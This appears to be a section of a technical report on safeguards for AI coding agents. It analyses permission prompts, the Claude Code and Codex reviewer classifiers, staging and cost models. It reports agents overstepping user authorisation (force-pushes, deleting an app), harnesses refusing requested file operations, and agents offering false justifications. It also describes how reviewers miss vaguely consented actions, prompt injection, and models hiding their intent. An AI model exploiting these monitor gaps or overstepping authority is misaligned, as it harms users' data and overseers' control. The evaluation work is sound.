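| | CoAgent | Cordon | Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible changes | happen in the real system, with a reverse script ready | stay in a private copy until the task passes its checks | happen immediately with compensation, or wait in a buffer |
| Irreversible actions | wait for earlier agents to commit | wait for checks on the whole task and any required approval | wait for the transaction to succeed and earlier conflicting work to finish |
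| Main weakness | a missing tag or faulty reverse script | effects that Cordon can't observe | an action in the wrong class |

Waiting works only if the agent can continue without a real reply. Atomix can report an email as queued, and the agent can carry on. But `npm install` can't continue without the packages it requests, so a harness has to allow the request or block it. If a transaction has two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues note that Atomix can then only record what went out, unless the outside services support a joint commit.

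### Operations and possible before-images

The costs in this table assume that someone sets up the protection before the command runs.

| Operation | What is lost | Could a before-image exist? | Layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change or delete an ordinary file | its contents | yes | file system | up to the size of the file |
| Repartition a disk | the boundaries between partitions | yes | a saved copy of the partition table | a few kilobytes |
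| Format a partition | names and folders, often the contents too | yes | undo file, block-level snapshot or virtual machine | the overwritten blocks; a full copy if none of these is in place |
| Write to a device file | whatever the blocks held | yes | block-level snapshot or virtual machine | the amount of data overwritten |
| Discard a whole device | all its contents | yes, for a virtual disk; otherwise only as a full copy | virtual machine or other hardware | a host snapshot, or the size of the data |
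| Erase a drive internally | everything on the drive | only as an earlier copy | other hardware | for 1 TB at 500 MB/s, about 33 minutes and 1 TB of space |
| Delete a live database | its tables and rows | yes | database copy, plus a continuous log for recent changes | the size of the database and the log |
| Delete snapshots, backups or Git history | the means of recovering earlier states | yes | storage the agent can't change | the size of the saved history |
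| Create a cloud server | the money spent while it runs | no, only compensation | the cloud provider | the charges up to termination |
| Reveal a secret | its confidentiality | no | none | replacing the secret, if possible |
| Send a message or payment | control over what the recipient does | no | none after sending; an outbox before | a delay beforehand; a correction or refund afterwards |

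## Who stops a dangerous command, the user or a second model?

A harness can't undo a command that leaks a password or makes a payment, so the user or a second model has to stop it before it runs. Harnesses usually leave this to the user, who reads the command and approves or rejects it. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added an option to have a second model, a classifier, review the command instead.

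In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers. To support the change, it published the results of an experiment in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research firm, hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

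The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
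| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers would have caught about 17 of them if they had spotted these at the same rate as the rest. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, so the testers added little protection.

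Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

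Anthropic sells the classifier and commissioned the study, so an independent replication would be useful. The testers also had little to lose. People paid to finish a task in a test environment may approve commands they would reject on their own laptops, so users are probably more careful than the study suggests. The planted commands may also have favoured the classifier, because written rules work best on obvious dangers. Real dangers can look routine, as the cleanup step that erased Sebastien Guillemot's home directory did. But obvious dangers should be easier for people to spot too, and the testers still missed six out of seven.

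Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in the same sessions. A reviewer who rejected every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, but would have been useless because no harmless command could run. The classifier's false-alarm rate comes from a separate test.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

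A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive. Suppose three out of every 100 commands deserve rejection. A user who rejects exactly those three has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects three at random and almost certainly lets bad commands through. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise come from more careless users or from newer models that propose fewer bad commands.

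OpenAI reports an even higher approval rate for its own automated reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this rate, 99.1%, favorably as a measure of usability. We can't infer much about safety from either company's figure without knowing how many requests should have been refused.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But the two rates aren't quite comparable, because a user who rejects a plan is often asking for a better one. Claude Code offers an option to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Many of these rejections are probably about the quality of the plan rather than danger.

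*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentage may not apply to developers in general. But the survey suggests that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review commands carefully, and reviewing the code afterwards won't reveal a deleted photo folder or a leaked key.

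### Habit and missing information

Researchers had found similar behaviour long before coding agents existed. People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work, along with studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Other studies found that the design of a browser warning changes how people respond to it.

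Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that a harness shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. This is a further objection to "don't ask again" rules.

In 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user's part in approval contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had turned the prompts off. These cases provide little evidence of how well people read prompts, since nobody was reviewing the commands. In 31, the user got a prompt that didn't contain enough information for a sound decision (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which the user can't learn from the prompt however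 carefully they read it.

A second model can fix the problem of attention because it doesn't get bored. But if it receives only the command, it has as little information as the user about what `python3 setup.py` will do.

Letting users write their own rules in advance doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. It compared user approval of each action, automated review by a model, and policies participants wrote about which consequences to permit. The written policies blocked less overreach than either other method, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

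### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Claude Code doesn't send every action to the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it goes through these steps in auto mode and stops at the first that applies:

1. It applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.
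2. It runs read-only actions, and edits inside the working directory, without a review. Some sensitive paths are exceptions.
3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The harness withholds what the agent wrote about its actions and what its tools returned.

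Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reasons for withholding the agent's explanations and tool output from the classifier. An agent can produce a persuasive but false explanation, for example that the user had already approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept it. Tool output can contain prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page to take control of a model. The classifier also rarely needs this material. For example, sending the project's passwords to an unknown website conflicts with the user's request whatever the agent read beforehand.

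Suppose an agent wants to cancel a job called `abc123`, which the user never mentioned. Without the tool output, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. But when Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's text and tool output, the classifier did worse on a test set of real dangerous actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

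The harness now supplies some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` to check for such work and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a `git push` is public. The classifier now blocks a forced recursive deletion, such as `rm -rf "$OUT"`, if its input doesn't show the variable's value. The agent can then write out the actual path for the classifier to judge.

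The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what a command would do, however the agent words it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should examine the script's contents. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and finally what the user has authorised. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the local copies.

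The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block the command if in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. Most reviews end at the first stage, so they are fast and use little compute.

### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

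| Test set | Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | dangerous action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage examines only what the first has flagged, so it can release a command but never block an additional one. False alarms therefore fall and misses rise. If practically all of the 10,000 tool calls were harmless, the first stage stopped about 850 of them and the second released all but about 40. The second stage also released some of the dangerous actions that the first had caught.

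The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for accidents, and Anthropic itself calls it "the honest number". But it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default and has many more rules.

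Even when a classifier has a low false-positive rate, most of its blocks can be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. This proportion depends heavily on the true share of dangerous actions, which is unknown.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. In one example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which replaces the history on the server and can erase other people's commits. The classifier treats the request as permission to do this. It can also treat a single earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording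 the instructions, but hasn't found a version that does more good than harm.

This kind of error would be hard to fix with better analysis of shell commands, because the classifier can already identify what the command does. It also has to infer what a person meant by a short, vague sentence. A user who reads the approval prompt has an advantage because they know what they meant.

Consent becomes even less clear when the agent passes part of its work to a subagent, a second agent it starts. The first agent writes the subagent's instructions, but they appear where the user's messages normally would, so everything in them looks authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, each action it takes, and its full record at the end.

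Anthropic wrote in March that a user who carefully reviews every action would arguably lose protection by switching to the classifier. In August it reported that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. The two statements are consistent if "manual review" means review by typical users, since the study of 1,053 testers suggests that they don't review very carefully. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people personally review important changes to production systems.

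### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

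Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose six of 10,000 sessions in each mode caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. The bias could also favor manual mode. We can't tell without the number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged.

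Users also chose the mode themselves. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so people may have used it more often for the databases and servers where serious harm is possible. The comparison agrees with the experiment on the testers, but would be weak evidence on its own.

### Tests by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most critical independent test. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 server-maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits. The user's goal was clear, but not exactly which resources the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. The researchers then checked 253 state-changing actions against their own record of what the user had authorised.

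Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't review every kind of change. Among the 160 that did, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so a block was almost no indication that an action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues point out that their tasks differ fundamentally from normal use and that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested the spring version, and people might have done badly on the same tasks too. But the result fits the error Anthropic describes. The classifier seems to work well when the command is clearly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant to allow. The study of 1,053 testers used only clearly dangerous commands.

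Anthropic commissioned two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which suggests that the improvements weren't limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

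The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automated reviewer. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the models resist attacks than of how well their reviewers catch them. Willison (2026), who has long warned about prompt injection in coding agents, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

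### How Codex's reviewer differs

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Commands that stay within the sandbox run without a review. Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.

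The two companies also disagree about what information the reviewer should receive. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look at files itself before deciding.

| | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | most shell commands and other actions not settled by a rule | requests to go beyond the sandbox |
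| Agent's explanations | withheld | visible messages included |
| Tool output | withheld | relevant parts included |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

Codex's reviewer could find out where the name `abc123` came from, while Claude Code's classifier can't. But Codex's reviewer is also exposed to any hostile text in the output and to the agent's own account of its actions. The error rates don't show which design is better, because the companies tested different cases and OpenAI's were artificial.

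OpenAI also counted every request that a user approved as harmless when it calculated the 0.9%, although the same article argues that tired users approve commands they don't understand. Some of the blocked requests may therefore have been dangerous, and the reviewer may have repeated some of the users' mistakes.

For prompt injection, OpenAI reports that Auto-review stopped 99.3% of artificial cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. The figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly let these cases through because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That rating may be reasonable for a few temporary files, but a deletion is serious only if someone needed the files and has no copy, and the reviewer can't tell whether that is so from the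 command alone.

OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. It says Auto-review can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Prompts that show the path

A reviewer, human or machine, would have an easier job if the prompt showed what a command was actually trying to do. YoloFS does this for files with what Zhong and colleagues call "progressive permission", in which the prompt names the file that a program is trying to open. Here is how the two kinds of prompt would differ under YoloFS's default settings:

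| What happens | A command prompt shows | A path prompt shows |
|---|---|---|
| a dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key | `cargo build` | a program wants to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa` |
| a script replaces a word in a file above the project | the whole script | `sed` wants to write to `../foo` |
| a cleanup deletes source files in the project | `make clean` | nothing, because YoloFS stages the deletion for later review |

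In the first two cases, the user can answer without understanding the program. For example, a request to read an SSH key during a build is suspicious whatever the build script contains. In the third, YoloFS leaves the user's review until the end of the task, when the user can check a list of the files that actually changed.

YoloFS also asks less often than most harnesses. On 112 simple file tasks, Zhong and colleagues counted how many times the user had to respond:

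| Harness | Average prompts per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 |
| Codex | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 0.9 |
| Copilot CLI | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.2 |

Most of the difference in prompts between Claude Code with and without YoloFS comes from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted. For files outside it, the average numbers of prompts were close, at 0.9 and 1.1. Fewer prompts should mean less habituation, but the experiment can't confirm this because an automated program answered every prompt with "allow", and with "don't ask again" where it could. Nobody has repeated the experiment with 1,053 testers using path prompts, so it isn't known how many more dangerous actions people would catch.

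Path prompts also leave the user with some difficult decisions. When `npm install` reads `~/.npmrc`, the user has to know that this is normal and that the file may contain an access token. The prompt can't show what the program will do with the token. A build that opens dozens of unfamiliar files could produce as many prompts as before unless the user approves a whole folder, which brings back the problem of broad rules. And a path doesn't show whether a command will make a payment or send a message to a customer.

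A person doesn't have to answer these more specific questions, and Claude Code already sends some of them to its classifier. When a sandboxed command tries to reach a new network address, the classifier checks the host and port, and it checks again after new material enters the conversation. Codex's reviewer similarly reviews blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders. In both cases the sandbox supplies a fact that the command's text might not have shown, and the model only has to judge whether that fact fits the user's request.

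## What do these protections cost in finished work?

Prompts, blocks and backup copies can prevent damage, but they also slow the agent down. The user has to answer the prompts, and the agent may sit idle until they do. The agent may fail a legitimate task because the harness blocks a command, or it may have to make the same call twice. Copying and reviewing add running time, and someone has to write and maintain the rules. These drawbacks also affect safety, because users can usually switch off a protection that annoys them.

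### 112 routine file tasks

Failures and repeated calls also occurred in the 112 file tasks on which Zhong and colleagues counted prompts. In each task, the agent had to perform one file operation, such as copying or deleting, on a path inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link. A program started each task in a fresh folder, answered the prompts and then checked the files.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | Gemini CLI |
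|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Success, paths outside the project | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% | 55% |
| Prompts per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Tool calls per task | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The fairest comparison is between Claude Code with and without YoloFS, because both used the same model. YoloFS more than halved the prompts, and the success rates differed by about one task in 112, so there was no measurable loss of finished work.

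Gemini CLI completed 92% of the tasks inside the project but only 55% of those outside it, mostly because its policy blocks outside paths. The user had asked for every one of these operations, so each refusal was a false alarm. The agent kept retrying, and the user still got an average of 2.3 prompts per outside task, more than with any other harness. Gemini CLI also ran on a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which may explain some of the failures.

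Codex completed everything but needed almost twice as many calls as Claude Code, because it had to repeat commands that its sandbox had blocked. Repeating a single file operation adds little time, but a ten-minute build that the sandbox blocks near the end might have to start over.

These results come from single operations on agent versions from early 2026, so they are weak evidence about long jobs or current defaults. The researchers also told the agents to use shell commands, whereas in normal work agents often use built-in tools, which follow different rules.

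The prompt counts are probably low, because the program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. It also answered immediately, while a person may take longer to notice a prompt than to answer it. Answering forty prompts at ten seconds each takes less than seven minutes, but a single prompt that appears just after the user leaves for lunch can delay the work by an hour.

### Running time

The copying sandbox that Yan described in December 2025 slowed a package installation by about 39%, although the stated slowdown was 14.5%. The stated figure would be correct for a command that normally takes about 12.6 seconds.

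Yan also timed only that one kind of command, in one project, and doesn't say how many times. Most of the extra 1.82 seconds went into copying the project, so the delay depends on the project's size and hardly on the command. The same delay would add 0.3% to a ten-minute build but make a one-word text replacement take many times longer. At that rate, a hundred commands would take about three minutes longer.

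YoloFS copies only the files a command changes. Zhong and colleagues tested it on a task adapted from a real series of Linux kernel changes, which involved building the kernel, editing files and rebuilding after each change. YoloFS took as long as the ordinary file system, apart from 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

A model that reviews commands also takes time. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests one that receives a short report of what a command did in a sandbox. Its median decision took 3.2 seconds, and 95% of decisions took no more than 6.4 seconds. Without the report, the median was almost the same, but the slowest 5% took more than 11.4 seconds. The sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. At that speed, a hundred reviews take five or six minutes, and nobody has to be present.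 The report raised the cost of using the model from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

Claude Code's classifier uses extra computation for each call. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for this in August 2026, so the remaining drawbacks for them are delay and mistaken blocks.

### A reviewer that halved the success rate

Zhuang and colleagues also compared AgentRewind with a reviewer that rejects unsafe actions. They ran the same 82 long tasks three times with each of two models. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row.

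| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries on after a failure | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The same, with a reviewer that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent starts again with notes on what failed | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent can rewind to an earlier point | 87.8% | 51.2% |

GPT-5.4 completed about 23 fewer of the 82 tasks when the reviewer was added. The reviewer made little difference with the smaller model, and the researchers don't explain why. Blocks also made the outcome less predictable. With the reviewer, only 40 of the 82 tasks ended the same way in all three GPT-5.4 runs.

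A different reviewer might reduce finished work less. This one was a small, four-billion-parameter model that saw at most the eight latest messages, and the system blocked an action whenever the reviewer failed or gave an unreadable answer. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many blocks were mistaken. In the one example they print, the reviewer seems right to have stopped the agent from altering a reference file, since the task prohibited this. The test counts only finished tasks, so it doesn't measure whether a reviewer prevented damage that the tasks' checks don't cover.

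The tasks may favour rewinding too. The researchers rewrote tasks from existing benchmarks as long assignments, in which a late mistake can spoil earlier work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks they left unchanged, rewinding raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%. They didn't test the reviewer on that benchmark.

Claude Code's classifier blocks harmless actions much less often, with a false-positive rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's test. But if mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 reviewed actions is still 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%.

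Whether an agent finishes its task after a block depends on what it does next. In two examples from *Shall We Approve?*, the reviewer gave a reason for the block and the agent finished the task safely. When the reviewer blocked a deployment tool that would have overwritten source code, the agent copied the files itself. When the reviewer blocked a database update that would also have dropped three tables, the agent made a backup and ran only the part it needed. By contrast, the tiny model in Yan's test sometimes kept retrying the command the sandbox had blocked.

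At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May have included a block by the classifier. This figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified or how many of those sessions finished their task, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the classifier catches things without slowing legitimate work. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so an unattended job may stop.

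### Why 25% more pull requests proves little

Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which it attributes to fewer interruptions. That is plausible, since an agent that doesn't wait for approval can work overnight, but Anthropic doesn't describe how it made the comparison.

The users chose auto mode themselves, so they may already have differed from those who didn't. Suppose heavy users submit ten pull requests a month and light users five, whichever mode they use. If half of the auto-mode users are heavy users, but only a fifth of the others are, the auto-mode group averages 7.5 pull requests and the other group averages 6. The auto-mode group then submits 25% more per user, even though the mode has no effect.

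Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers. They also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be better at supervising it. Comparing the same people before and after they switched to automatic approval would remove some of the bias from these differences between users, but a new model released in the meantime could also raise their output.

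Anthropic could solve the problem by giving auto mode to a randomly chosen half of the teams that want it and comparing the two halves a month later. It would also need a better measure of finished work than the number of pull requests, since an agent can split the same work into more of them and reviewers may reject some.

### Rules that stop working

Allow rules are supposed to reduce interruptions, but they need maintenance. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of several faults in the rules. A path-handling bug made Claude Code ignore some users' saved rules and keep asking about commands they had already approved. In another case, saving a new rule corrupted the settings file and destroyed all the saved permissions. A VS Code extension put a `cd` command in front of every shell command, so the user's rules no longer matched. Some Codex users chose "don't ask again" and got the same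 prompt again, and others counted 20 to 30 prompts per task even with full access turned on.

Developers may have fixed these bugs since, but a user who still gets the prompt after writing a rule has a strong incentive to turn off prompts altogether. Organisations also have to maintain their allow-lists. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's featured customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained allow-lists.

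### How users remove the protection

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for the shell tool by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5% of these rules allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node.js with any arguments. An interpreter can delete files, read passwords and start other programs, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing everything.

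It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Almost half of active users have effectively given up command approval in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Some of these may run in a disposable virtual machine, where bypassing the checks is more reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. It reports that 62% of users have either used this mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret because it includes both users who permanently approved a single command, such as `npm test`, and users who turned off every check.

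The figures don't show why people do this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed practitioners, who described giving up on reviewing permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or too much detail. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass the checks entirely.

A stricter protection can prevent less harm overall if users turn it off more often. Suppose one protection stops 90% of dangerous commands when it is on, but users turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, it stops 67.5% of them, fewer than a weaker protection that stops 75% and that everyone leaves on.

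### A Cursor user who lost 90% of a project

One Cursor user seems to have lost most of a project because they had turned off a protection. In *Help needed asap!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Jonneal3 describes an agent that suddenly started deleting an entire app. The user clicked stop, and Cursor shut down. When it reopened, 90% of the app was gone, along with the chat history and the checkpoints that could have restored the files. The project was about a week old. The user hadn't yet pushed anything to GitHub and had planned to set up Git that evening.

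Another forum member explained that an agent could normally do this only with automatic running on and delete protection off, and advised keeping the protection on. Jonneal3 replied that the agent needed to delete files because it often created duplicates. Zhong and colleagues infer from this reply that the user had disabled the protection, although the user never says so outright. A fault in Cursor is also possible, since a second user in the thread reported a similar loss and nobody established the cause.

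If Zhong and colleagues are right, the user had to choose between keeping the protection on, which would have let duplicates pile up or required repeated approvals to delete them, and turning it off, which would have let the agent delete everything else too. Staging would have avoided this choice, because the user could have checked the deletions before they took effect.

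## Should an unrecoverable command be paused or denied?

Staging lets a user check file changes before they take effect, but it doesn't cover a write to a physical disk or a message to a customer. A harness that doesn't run such a command immediately has to pause or deny it. Current harnesses do both, sometimes with the same command.

### Reasons to pause and reasons to deny

Users sometimes want an unrecoverable command to run. An engineer who asks an agent to prepare a memory card for a Raspberry Pi is asking it to overwrite the card. If the harness denies the overwrite, the agent can still download and check the image, but the engineer has to write it to the card manually. If the harness pauses instead, the engineer, who knows which card is in the reader, can approve or reject the command with one answer.

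Grith, a program that supervises agents, denies commands that format a disk or write directly to it, instead of pausing them. According to *destructive action* in its documentation, these commands "have no legitimate use inside a supervised agent" and can't be undone. The memory card is a counterexample, but such tasks are rare in most software work, and the engineer can run the one command personally.

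Two other arguments for denial concern the reviewer. People approve prompts out of habit, and a mistaken approval of an unrecoverable command can't be undone. There may also be no one present to answer the prompt.

In *How should coding agents enforce approval boundaries*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one developer recommends two gates. Fixed rules first block whole classes of action, such as deleting and sending, and people then approve or reject what remains. The developer would not sort commands by expected damage, because the system being controlled would produce the estimate, whereas a command's target is observable. However, the target is observable only if it is written out in the command rather than hidden in a variable or script. Another contributor would sort commands by reversibility, since a user who can undo a change quickly can also correct a bad approval.

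Supporters of pausing can reply that users approve prompts out of habit because they see so many. If a harness prompted only for unrecoverable commands, the user might see one prompt a week and might read it. This is plausible, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Nobody appears to have tested prompts that are rare. If the user is away, the harness can pause the command for a limited time and then deny it, as YoloFS does with file access.

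### A cost model

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. It measures everything in minutes of work:

- *p* is the chance that the command is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful command runs.
- *V* is the cost of refusing a legitimate command.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting someone to review it.
- *h* is the share of harmful commands that the reviewer stops.

| Response | Average cost per command |
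|---|---|
| Allow | pL |
| Pause | c + p(1 − h)L |
| Deny | (1 − p)V |

Pausing always costs the interruption, plus the loss from harmful commands that the reviewer approves. Denying costs something only when the command was legitimate. The model assumes that reviewers approve every legitimate command and that a denial prevents the harm. Denying is then cheaper than pausing when:

```
L  >  ((1 − p)V − c) / (p(1 − h))
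```

As an illustration, suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, refusing a legitimate one wastes 10 minutes, and an interruption takes half a minute. The top of the fraction is then 9.99 − 0.5 = 9.49 minutes. In Anthropic's experiment, *h* was 0.136 for the human testers and 0.89 for the classifier. With the testers' figure, the bottom is 0.001 × (1 − 0.136) = 0.000864, and the threshold is about 10,984 minutes, or 183 hours.

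| | Reviewer stops 13.6% | Reviewer stops 89% |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001: pausing is cheapest between | 61 and 183 hours | 9 and 1,438 hours |
| p = 0.05: pausing is cheapest between | 1.2 and 3.5 hours | 0.2 and 27 hours |

Allowing the command loses the least time when the possible loss is below each range, and denying it loses the least when the possible loss is above. Denying is therefore best once the possible loss exceeds about four and a half working weeks with a poor reviewer, or about 36 with a good one. If one command in 20 is harmful, both thresholds fall by a factor of about 50, so there is much more reason to deny commands that a harness can identify as suspicious.

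There is also no range of losses for which pausing is best unless *c* is less than h(1 − p)V. In the first row, an interruption must therefore take up less than 1.4 minutes with the weaker reviewer, or 8.9 minutes with the stronger one. A prompt that breaks a developer's concentration for five minutes isn't worth showing to the weaker reviewer, who approves nearly everything.

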